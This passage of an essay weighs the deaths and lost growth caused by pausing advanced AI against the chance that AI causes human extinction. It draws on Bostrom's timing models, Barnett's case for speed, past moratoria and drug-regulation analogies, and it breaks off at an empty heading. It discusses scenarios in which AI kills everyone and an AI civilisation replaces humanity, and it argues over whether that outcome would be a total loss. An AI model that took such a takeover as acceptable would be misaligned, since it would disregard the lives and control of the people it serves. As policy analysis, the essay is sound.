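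That number comes to about 62 million deaths a year, which is accurate. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) give 63 million for 2025 in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date. It is harder to estimate how many of these people better AI would have saved.

### How many deaths a delay could cause

All 62 million deaths would count against a year's delay only if advanced AI ended death on the day it arrived, which even Bostrom does not expect. In his main scenario, rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, nearly 6 million would still die each year, mostly from accidents, violence and suicide. Even ending ageing completely would prevent about 57 million deaths a year, so a year's delay would realistically lead to fewer than 62 million deaths.

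| Share of deaths that better AI would prevent | Deaths per day of delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,700 | 155,000 | 620,000 |
| 10% | 17,000 | 1.55 million | 6.2 million |
| 100% (the ceiling) | 170,000 | 15.5 million | 62 million |

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and cancer about 10 million. An AI that prevented 1% of all deaths would save about as many lives as ending malaria would. To prevent 10%, it would have to save as many lives as preventing more than half of all cancer deaths would.

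Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence would not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients all over the world. A short delay in building such systems could still lead to many deaths, though they would come years later. Suppose a better model would find a treatment that saves a million people a year, and that running trials and building factories takes ten years. If the model arrives a year late, patients get the treatment in year 11 instead of year 10, and a million people die whom it would have saved.

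A delay in AI does less harm when something else is holding medicine up. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing took most of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved almost no additional lives. The same applies where promising drugs already wait for trial places, money or staff. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a model that could pick out the ones likely to work would also ease the bottleneck in trials.

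Doctors and scientists would also keep existing models during a pause, and Rodriguez says that people have barely begun to use what these models can do. Katja Grace made a similar point about much weaker systems in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought the narrow AI of the time could help a lot with longevity, especially if developers moved effort from general models to medical ones. If existing models help to cure a disease during a pause, its patients no longer need a better model, so the pause does less harm.

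The share of a year's deaths due to a year's delay therefore depends mostly on what the next models would do. If they found ordinary treatments somewhat faster, the share might be 1%, or perhaps a few per cent. If they let doctors reverse ageing, the delay would account for most deaths, because most people die of age-related illness. These estimates differ by a factor of about 50, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

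A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. An 80-year-old who misses a cancer drug may lose five or ten years, but someone who dies a year before a cure for ageing loses far more, since a person with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live another 1,400 years on average. At ten years each, 620,000 deaths amount to 6.2 million lost years of life, and at 1,400 years each, about 870 million. Anyone who dismisses the harm of delay is probably assuming that lifespans will stay roughly the same, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on them becoming much longer.

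### Who would bear the cost

A needless delay would hurt some people much more than others. A healthy 30-year-old can wait five years for better medicine and lose very little, but a 75-year-old with heart disease may not live that long. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer AI to arrive sooner, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off should favour a shorter delay than someone who counts everybody equally.

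One reply is that a death at 85 is a smaller tragedy than a death at 25, because the older person has already had a full life. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they so often bring pain and loneliness, and that better medicine would change this. Even now, old people value their remaining time more than others assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time.

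Bostrom's argument is weaker for the poor than for the old. Malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, although doctors have known how to prevent and treat it for decades. Many people in poor countries die because they can't get treatments that already exist, so delivering those treatments may matter more to them than how soon new ones are invented. A pause on training stronger models would not stop anyone from delivering existing treatments or using existing AI to help. But poor countries would still wait longer for any inventions the stronger models would have made possible.

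Old people also care about their grandchildren, who have more to lose from a catastrophe, and young people care about their parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Even so, a young supporter of a pause should admit that some of the harm from a pause would fall on other people.

### Lost growth and other dangers

Advanced AI could also make people richer. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year and normally grows by about 3%. If better AI raised that to 4% but arrived a year late, the economy would from then on be about 1% smaller than without the delay. At today's size, that is a loss of over $1 trillion a year. In some simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would raise growth roughly tenfold. If growth rose to 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about a fifth smaller for as long as the fast growth lasted.

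Predictions of 30% growth are somewhat doubtful because AI has not yet had large effects on economic output. Existing models would probably still raise growth during a pause. Bostrom suggests that a pause could also do harm by causing a recession and making people more pessimistic, leading them to fight over existing resources. He does not estimate how likely this is.

Better AI might also have protected people from other dangers, such as a world war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of these kills a billion people, which is an average of a million deaths a year. If better AI would have halved that chance, each year of delay would lead to an average of 500,000 more deaths, nearly as many as in the first row of the table.

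Delay could just as well be a net benefit, because a model that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a virus. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. He treats this as a reason not to wait long once superintelligence exists, since an aligned one could bring the other dangers under control. But a pause that starts earlier might prevent some of those dangers from appearing.

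### The case for hurrying

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that it is normally good to speed up technology. If a cure for cancer arrives in 5 years instead of 15, it saves the people who would have died in the ten years between. He thinks the same holds for AI, whose effects he expects to be overwhelmingly positive. He makes an exception for technologies that waiting would make much safer, but on present evidence he does not believe AI is one of them.

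The history of penicillin supports his general rule. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace notes that around 1930 about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. Penicillin would not have saved all of them, but a great many people must have died because of the eleven-year delay. The delay happened because people didn't get round to the research, not because anyone had banned it, and those who died as a result didn't know that a drug could have saved them.

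During a one-year pause in 2026, people could keep finding uses for the AI they already had. It would be like a year without better generators in the 1880s, with engineers still wiring houses and inventing appliances for the existing current. Some opponents instead compare a pause to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the inventions of the next century, but that is a fair comparison for a permanent halt, not a one-year pause.

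Barnett's rule is a presumption, so people who want to slow a technology down must give their reasons. Supporters of an AI slowdown can accept this and cite the evidence about catastrophe. But if AI turns out to have been safe, Barnett is right that having it sooner would have been better.

### Whether a pause would end

All these losses grow with the length of the delay, so it matters whether a short pause would stay short. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of turning into a 30-year halt. The average delay is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 years, and three of those years come from the possible 30-year halt. If better AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the average toll rises from 6.2 million deaths to about 24 million.

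In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett put the chance of something like this much higher. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold advanced AI back for more than ten years, under restrictions with no fixed end. Governments could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or pass rules too strict for anyone to meet. He thought extension was the natural outcome, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, and a pause that waits for proof could last for decades. Governments might also put off ending a pause because they fear overhang.

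More recently, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that cheaper chips and growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market mood. If a pause broke that momentum, it would probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, leaving only the slow fall in chip prices to drive progress.

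This would make a pause much longer, but not permanent. Barnett notes that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. At that rate, if investors cut their spending on training to a tenth after a pause, that smaller budget would buy as much computing power as before in about seven to ten years. A one-year pause could therefore delay AI progress by most of a decade. AI has already recovered from two winters, in the 1970s and around 1990. Investors would also have less reason to leave this time, because AI companies would still earn money from their existing models.

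Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to take seriously. In 2022 she called it "so wild" that she could not usefully argue against it, since she was probably missing the reasoning. Her 2026 reply, that people are unlikely to forget about something so useful, is better but incomplete. Germany gave up nuclear power without forgetting about it, and people can forbid a technology even when they know it is valuable. Grace herself gave examples to show that societies can hold back valuable technologies. In one, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples also show that societies can hold back such technologies for decades.

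Supporters of a pause also disagree about whether it should end soon. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) favors a global pause that would hopefully last decades, and says people might use that time to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. That may be the right policy if AI is as dangerous as he thinks. But someone who wants such a long pause cannot reassure an audience that a false alarm would delay AI by only a few years.

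Barnett's own argument gives a reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent. He thinks any country that broke a worldwide pause could become immensely rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined, and that only a global police state could prevent this for more than a few decades. One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted such a state. If so, the pause would collapse, which would be bad for safety but would limit the delay. If governments did build a police state, the damage could outlast the pause. Barnett points out that decades of communist rule still affect how East Germans vote.

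### What happened to earlier moratoria

Past moratoria, or temporary bans, have ended in very different ways.

| What stopped | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists had met to discuss the risks | Most resumed under safety rules after a conference in February 1975 |
| Nuclear weapons tests, 1958 | One year at first | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
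| US funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Until a review was complete | Funding resumed in 2017; President Trump ordered a new pause in 2025 |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging case, because it did the field little harm. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable containment, though the most hazardous experiments stayed off limits. Researchers had still made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and US regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

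The biologists' pause resembles an AI pause in that experts asked for it before anyone had been hurt. But the biologists were a small group with little money at stake, and they could test the danger gradually, using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Their fear faded as they worked without accidents. AI developers can also start by testing weak models, but they may learn little from this about a much stronger one. The biologists also knew which experiments they had stopped and when they would meet to discuss them. An AI pause would need similarly clear limits and a planned time to review them.

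A pause can become permanent even if it has an end date, as happened in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months while it reviewed their safety. By that summer it had passed a law to close every reactor. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air.

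The German case is a little less alarming than it looks, because Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power and had only recently postponed the date. The three-month pause gave a long-standing anti-nuclear movement the chance to succeed. Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors but has been restarting some of them since 2015. An AI pause would be most likely to become permanent where many people already wanted to get rid of AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, and Barnett warns that such people could take over the policy.

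Building new nuclear plants stayed legal in the US, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, which Barnett's essay attributes partly to regulators who kept tightening the rules. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Peter Lang estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide by 2015 if it had kept growing and getting cheaper as it did in its early years. That upper figure rests on a very optimistic assumption, since few technologies keep up their early pace for half a century. But even a tenth of it would far exceed the combined death toll of all nuclear accidents so far.

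Restrictions on nuclear power did harm largely because utilities burned coal and gas instead, which kill people every day. If better AI does not arrive, people fall back on existing AI and human experts, who are at least no worse than before. A reactor accident also does not threaten everybody on Earth, as an AI catastrophe could. The politics are similar, though. Voters can picture a reactor accident, but nobody can name the people who died from the extra coal smoke. Patients who died waiting for an AI-designed drug would be just as hard to identify.

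Grace may well be right that people return to useful technologies, but the return can take decades. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would reopen it.

These cases also suggest how delays under the current AI proposals could last longer than intended. If Congress never agreed on the federal rules that would end the Sanders–Casar pause, the pause would continue even though nobody had voted to make it permanent. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much safer in this respect, but an agency could extend it, so the law would need to specify the grounds for an extension and how often one is allowed.

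### Drug approval as a choice between two mistakes

Drug regulators can make the same two mistakes as people deciding whether to slow AI. They sometimes approve a drug that harms patients or does nothing, and they sometimes hold back one that would have saved lives. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and her caution kept it off the American market.

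From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees that let it hire more staff and review drugs faster. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting good drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe. By these estimates, the earlier delays had done more harm than good.

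Under the usual standard for testing new drugs, a drug that does not work has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A stricter standard lets fewer useless drugs through but also rejects more good ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used data on the harm each disease does to find the standard that minimises the total harm from both mistakes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best standard gave a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the chance was 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual standard.

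Their result fits Bostrom's comparison with a dying patient, because it makes sense to take more risk with a cure when the illness is worse. But the calculation relies on features of drugs that advanced AI lacks. A bad drug harms only the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. Regulators also see the results of a trial on a few hundred or thousand patients before they decide about everyone else, whereas nobody can test superintelligence on a small part of the world first. If a wrong approval could kill everyone, the same method would give a far stricter standard than 2.5%, though nobody could calculate the exact figure without trial data.

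The comparison also shows how blame pushes drug regulators towards too much delay. A regulator who approves another thalidomide will face its victims in court and on television, but one who delays a good drug by a year will rarely hear from the families of those who died waiting. AI companies now mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, and they are likely to err towards speed because they earn money from the release while everyone shares the danger. If a government agency took over those decisions, it could easily develop the drug regulator's bias towards delay instead.

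## Calculating when a delay is worth it

To decide whether a delay is worth these losses, we have to compare them with the danger it removes. A delay pays when

risk reduction × what a catastrophe would destroy > cost of the delay

The break-even risk reduction is the harm from the delay divided by the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose better AI would prevent 10% of all deaths. A year's delay would then lead to about 6.2 million deaths, while human extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

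This calculation treats every death as an equal loss. Someone who misses an ordinary new treatment might lose 10 years of life, but extinction would take about 40 from the average person, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.02 percentage points. If AI would end ageing, a year's delay would lead to about 57 million deaths, and the people who died would lose the same very long lives that extinction would take from everyone else. The break-even point would then be about 0.7 percentage points. So people who expect more from AI should demand a larger risk reduction before they accept a delay.

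These sums count only people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people matter too, which makes extinction a far greater loss. Nick Bostrom took the impersonal view in 2003 and the person-affecting view in 2026, and reached almost opposite conclusions.

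### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of the AI race often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom prefers comparing it to surgery on a dying patient, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safe. But without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, most of them within a few decades. A sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is, how long she can expect to live without it, and whether surgeons are likely to get better at it soon.

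In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. With it, they live 1,400 years if all goes well and die at once if it doesn't. If x is the probability that everyone dies, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is longer than the 40 years without it as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

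The 97% figure compares launching with never launching, so it doesn't apply to a pause. A pause ends, and the people who survive it can still hope to live 1,400 years. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% now and ten years of work would cut it to 10%. Launching now gives an average of 700 years of life. If 22% of people die during the ten years, waiting gives about 990, so waiting is much better even though 50% is far below 97%.

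### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. The risk shrinks by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best to launch immediately unless research is extraordinarily fast. If it starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and often short when research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. It is longest when the risk is very high and shrinks slowly. For example, a 99% risk that shrinks by a thousandth each year justifies waiting 58 years.

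We can turn this model into a simple rule. Let r be the current risk, m the share of people who die each year, and L the average number of years people live after a successful launch. Launching now gives an average of (1 − r)L years. Waiting a year changes this in three ways:

- People get about one more year of ordinary life.
- The chance of success rises, which adds L times the fall in risk.
- A share m of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − r chance of living L years, which costs m(1 − r)L.

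Waiting is better when the two gains exceed the loss. Dividing everything by L gives the rule:

wait while the yearly fall in risk > m(1 − r) − 1/L

Suppose the risk is 10% and falling by one percentage point a year, and L is 1,400. Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The right-hand side is then 0.025 × 0.9 − 1/1,400, or about 2.2 points. The risk is falling more slowly than that, so we should launch. But only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. If we use that rate for m, the right-hand side drops to about 0.6 points. The risk is falling faster than that, so we should wait.

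Both death rates are reasonable, but for different lengths of delay. In a population of 8.2 billion, a rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The death rate among people alive today will start low and rise as they age, averaging roughly 2.5% over the rest of their lives. Today's rate is the right one for a delay of a year or two, while the 2.5% average suits a delay of several decades or a choice between now and never.

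Changing only the death rate in Bostrom's formula makes a large difference to the best wait.

| Risk at the start | How much it shrinks each year | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | By a tenth | None | None |
| 5% | By half | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | By a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | By half | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | By a tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
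| 50% | By half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The estimates of 11 and 20 years are somewhat too high, because the death rate of people alive today would rise during such a wait. Even so, Bostrom's model overstates the deaths from short delays about threefold.

By the same rule, at today's death rate, anyone who puts the total risk below about 0.7% should reject a one-year delay, even if it would remove all of that risk. This group includes the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%. If the risk is 3%, a one-year delay has to remove more than a fifth of it to be worthwhile, and if the risk is 10%, about a sixteenth is enough. These figures assume that AI would end ageing. If it would only bring ordinary treatments, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

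The rule hardly depends on the choice of 1,400 years, which some readers complained was arbitrary because people might live for a million years after a successful launch. With a risk of 10% and today's death rate, increasing L from 1,400 years to a million raises the bar from 0.61 to 0.68 percentage points.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. First he adds discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count for only about 33, and the 40 years without one count for about 18. Discounting reduces what people could gain far more than what they are risking, so they should be more careful.

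Bostrom also supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes launching more attractive. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so a model in which 80 years are worth exactly twice as much as 40 doesn't describe most people's preferences. He takes the strength of this aversion from studies in health economics.

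The table adds these steps one at a time, keeping his death rate of 2.5%. The first column of results follows from his formulas and covers a choice between launching now and never launching. The other two columns give the waiting times he found to be best when the risk shrinks by a tenth each year.

| Version of the model | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
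|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the 97% figure by more than half. But when life after the launch is also much better, discounting can favor launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. In the example of a 10% risk falling by one point a year, at today's death rate, discounting and a doubled quality of life raise the yearly fall needed to justify waiting from 0.6 points to about 1.8, so launching is again better than waiting. Many philosophers think a government should not value people's lives less just because they are further in the future, and anyone who agrees should use the 0.6-point threshold.

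The best wait can also end with a risk that most people would find appalling. In the last row of the table, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. By then the risk is falling too slowly to make up for the deaths that would occur during a longer wait and people's impatience for the benefits.

### A short pause once the system exists

So far the model has assumed that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system and can test it, adjust it and use it in their work. In his example, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

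Suppose the system is five years away, and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. If the risk is 5% today, the best pause after the system arrives lasts 3.6 months. If the risk is 20%, the best pause is 9.4 months, and if it is 50%, 1.3 years. If people can also speed up development, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". From a 20% risk, that means building the system immediately and pausing for 1.3 years before launching it.

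Many of the best pauses in his results last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumed research would slow down at those points. We can conclude from the model that a pause should end when it stops being productive, but not that a late pause should be short, because the specific lengths come from his assumptions.

Bostrom also assumes in his main model that a system harms nobody until its developers launch it. Gan counted the danger of keeping a powerful model in the laboratory, and found that most of the value of a pause comes from starting early. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports counting this danger, since one of the models involved was unreleased. Bostrom also tests a version in which the death rate doubles once the system exists, for instance because similar AI helps people make new weapons. The best pauses in that version are somewhat shorter.

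In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the finished system is, and developers learn more by testing it. They should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. When the system is five years away and research is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another case, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. These tests are weak by design, and a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

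Bostrom warns that his models are not a policy recommendation. They assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody controls it. A clumsy attempt to slow AI could also make things worse. For example, a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI research into military projects with less oversight. He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead on extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

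### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts that this warning is enough. He worries that AI executives will take the paper as encouragement to race, and that Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom did tell readers something similar, writing that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

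Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would go to prison however good the odds were. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in a comment on the paper. Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision, but that someone can still work out the odds for her.

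The paper's averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would produce an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have had. In the simplest model this counts as an improvement, though almost nobody would consider it one. Bostrom's risk-averse version gives the extra centuries less weight, but it still assumes that everyone who survives gets the same long life. If only the rich could afford the new medicine, the poor would be taking the risk for much less benefit.

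Several readers pointed out that people might live longer without AI. Ordinary research might slow ageing within a few decades, and a few companies already preserve the brains of dead people in the hope that somebody can revive them later. Bostrom calculates how the best pause would change if the death rate collapsed before the launch. If the system already existed and had a 50% risk, for example, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he gives no probability for such a collapse, and he assumes in his main results that it won't happen.

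He answered that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that progress has been slow. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. People would keep existing models during a pause, so that possibility weakens the case against pausing. If those models helped doctors halve the death rate, the bar in the example with a 10% risk would fall from 0.6 points to less than 0.3.

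Oliver Habryka of LessWrong attacked the person-affecting view itself. He argued that practically any elected politician would call universal infertility a terrible disaster, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. He added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to just looking after their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

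The evidence on public opinion is mixed. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly, but many more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Even modest concern for future generations can change the answer. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the simplest timing model, with Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 20%, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a selfish person would wait 8 months and launch with a risk of about 19%. Someone willing to make that sacrifice would wait nearly 11 years and launch with a risk of about 6%.

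### If AI makes people richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it, and they have to decide when to permanently stop using it. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

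How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer if they survive but would carry a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks so fast that even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

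Longer lives are worth more risk than greater wealth, because a person's hundredth year can be as good as their fiftieth, while a second million dollars does less for them than the first. On the second set of assumptions, people offered unlimited wealth in a single gamble should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction. If winning would also double their remaining lifespan, they should accept up to a 57% chance. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's own model also rises greatly when AI reduces death rates. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

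Jones's main example can't show whether a pause is worth it, because the yearly risk stays at 1% however long people wait. In earlier work he argued that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, since they have more to lose and need extra income less. That reasoning could justify slowing growth, but Leopold Aschenbrenner used a similar idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) to argue that faster growth could make the world rich enough to afford protection sooner.

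### Counting future generations

Bostrom made the classic case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on the impersonal view, a delay loses far less value than extinction. Humanity and its descendants could live among the stars for billions of years. If a billion good years lie ahead, a one-year delay loses a billionth of their value, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years, which is about the figure Bostrom gave.

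The case doesn't depend on such enormous numbers. If civilisation would last only another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, the break-even point for a one-year delay would still be lower than for people alive today.

| Whose lives count, and what AI would bring | Break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now; AI ends ageing | 0.6 to 0.7 points |
| People alive now; AI prevents 10% of deaths with ordinary treatments | 0.02 points |
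| All future people, for 10,000 years | 0.01 points |
| All future people, for a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

Supporters of a pause sometimes estimate the dollar value of the whole future. One such calculation compares a 50% chance of a good outcome from building superintelligence by 2034 with a 70% chance from waiting until 2100. It assumes that a good outcome in 2034 is worth about $10²⁶, a trillion times the yearly output of today's world economy, and that the deaths and suffering during the 66-year wait cost 1% of that. The expected value is then about $5 × 10²⁵ for 2034 and $6.9 × 10²⁵ for 2100, which clearly favors waiting.

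The dollar values hardly affect the result, because any sufficiently large future gives the same one. The result depends on the 20 points of extra safety, which the calculation assumes without evidence. The delay would break even with half a point.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else destroys civilisation before 2100. If the chance that something else does were above about 28%, or about 0.5% a year, launching in 2034 would be better. That risk is high but not absurd if engineered viruses become easy to make.

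Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it could give from other threats, such as bioweapons and nuclear war. The waiting rule covers this case too if m stands for the yearly probability that something else ends civilisation, instead of the share of people who die. 1/L is then practically zero. If that probability is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 10%, waiting is right as long as the risk from AI falls by more than 0.09 points a year. So even people who care only about the very long term should launch once safety research has slowed to almost nothing, if other dangers remain.

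### If AIs outlived us

Matthew Barnett, who thinks it is normally good to speed up technology, argues that this case for delay tacitly assumes that human extinction caused by AI would be a total loss. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, AIs that did so could go on to build a civilisation and spread through the galaxy. If they were conscious, their lives might be worth as much as ours. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, should then count only the difference in value between a human future and an AI one. Barnett thinks people who treat the loss as total are giving special value to the human species.

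He still thinks human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if that is the main loss, he argues, we should again weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress would save, and he would then favour speed unless the risk is high. He also rejects any morality in which the number of possible future people makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing.

One reply is that we have no good reason to expect an AI civilisation to be valuable. The AIs might not be conscious, or they might fill the galaxy with something pointless. Barnett answers that we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, and that assuming it would be worse is a prejudice. Others openly value humanity for its own sake. Barnett accepts that as a moral preference, but says it isn't impartial utilitarianism.

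His objection is also weaker than it looks, because the numbers are so large. Suppose an AI civilisation would on average be 99% as valuable as a human one. Extinction would then destroy only 1% of the future's value, which raises the break-even point a hundredfold. With a billion years ahead, the break-even point would still be only 0.00001 percentage points. The case for delay on behalf of future generations disappears only if the AI future would on average be at least as good as ours.

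Barnett's uncertainty is a reason to wait. If humans stay in control, they can study AIs to find out whether AIs are conscious, and later decide to share the future with them or even hand it over. People lose that choice if AI takes control first. A utilitarian who has no idea which future is better should want to keep both options open, as long as the delay doesn't expose humanity to too many other dangers and people would use the time to find out.

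## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

All these calculations need a figure for the risk, and nobody has a reliable one. Many people who want a slowdown say they can argue for it without such a figure. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column The Irish Times reprinted from the Financial Times in September 2026, gives no probability but calls slowing down rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain".

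Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. A roulette player knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, whereas people facing Knightian uncertainty know the outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases.

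### Avoiding the worst outcome

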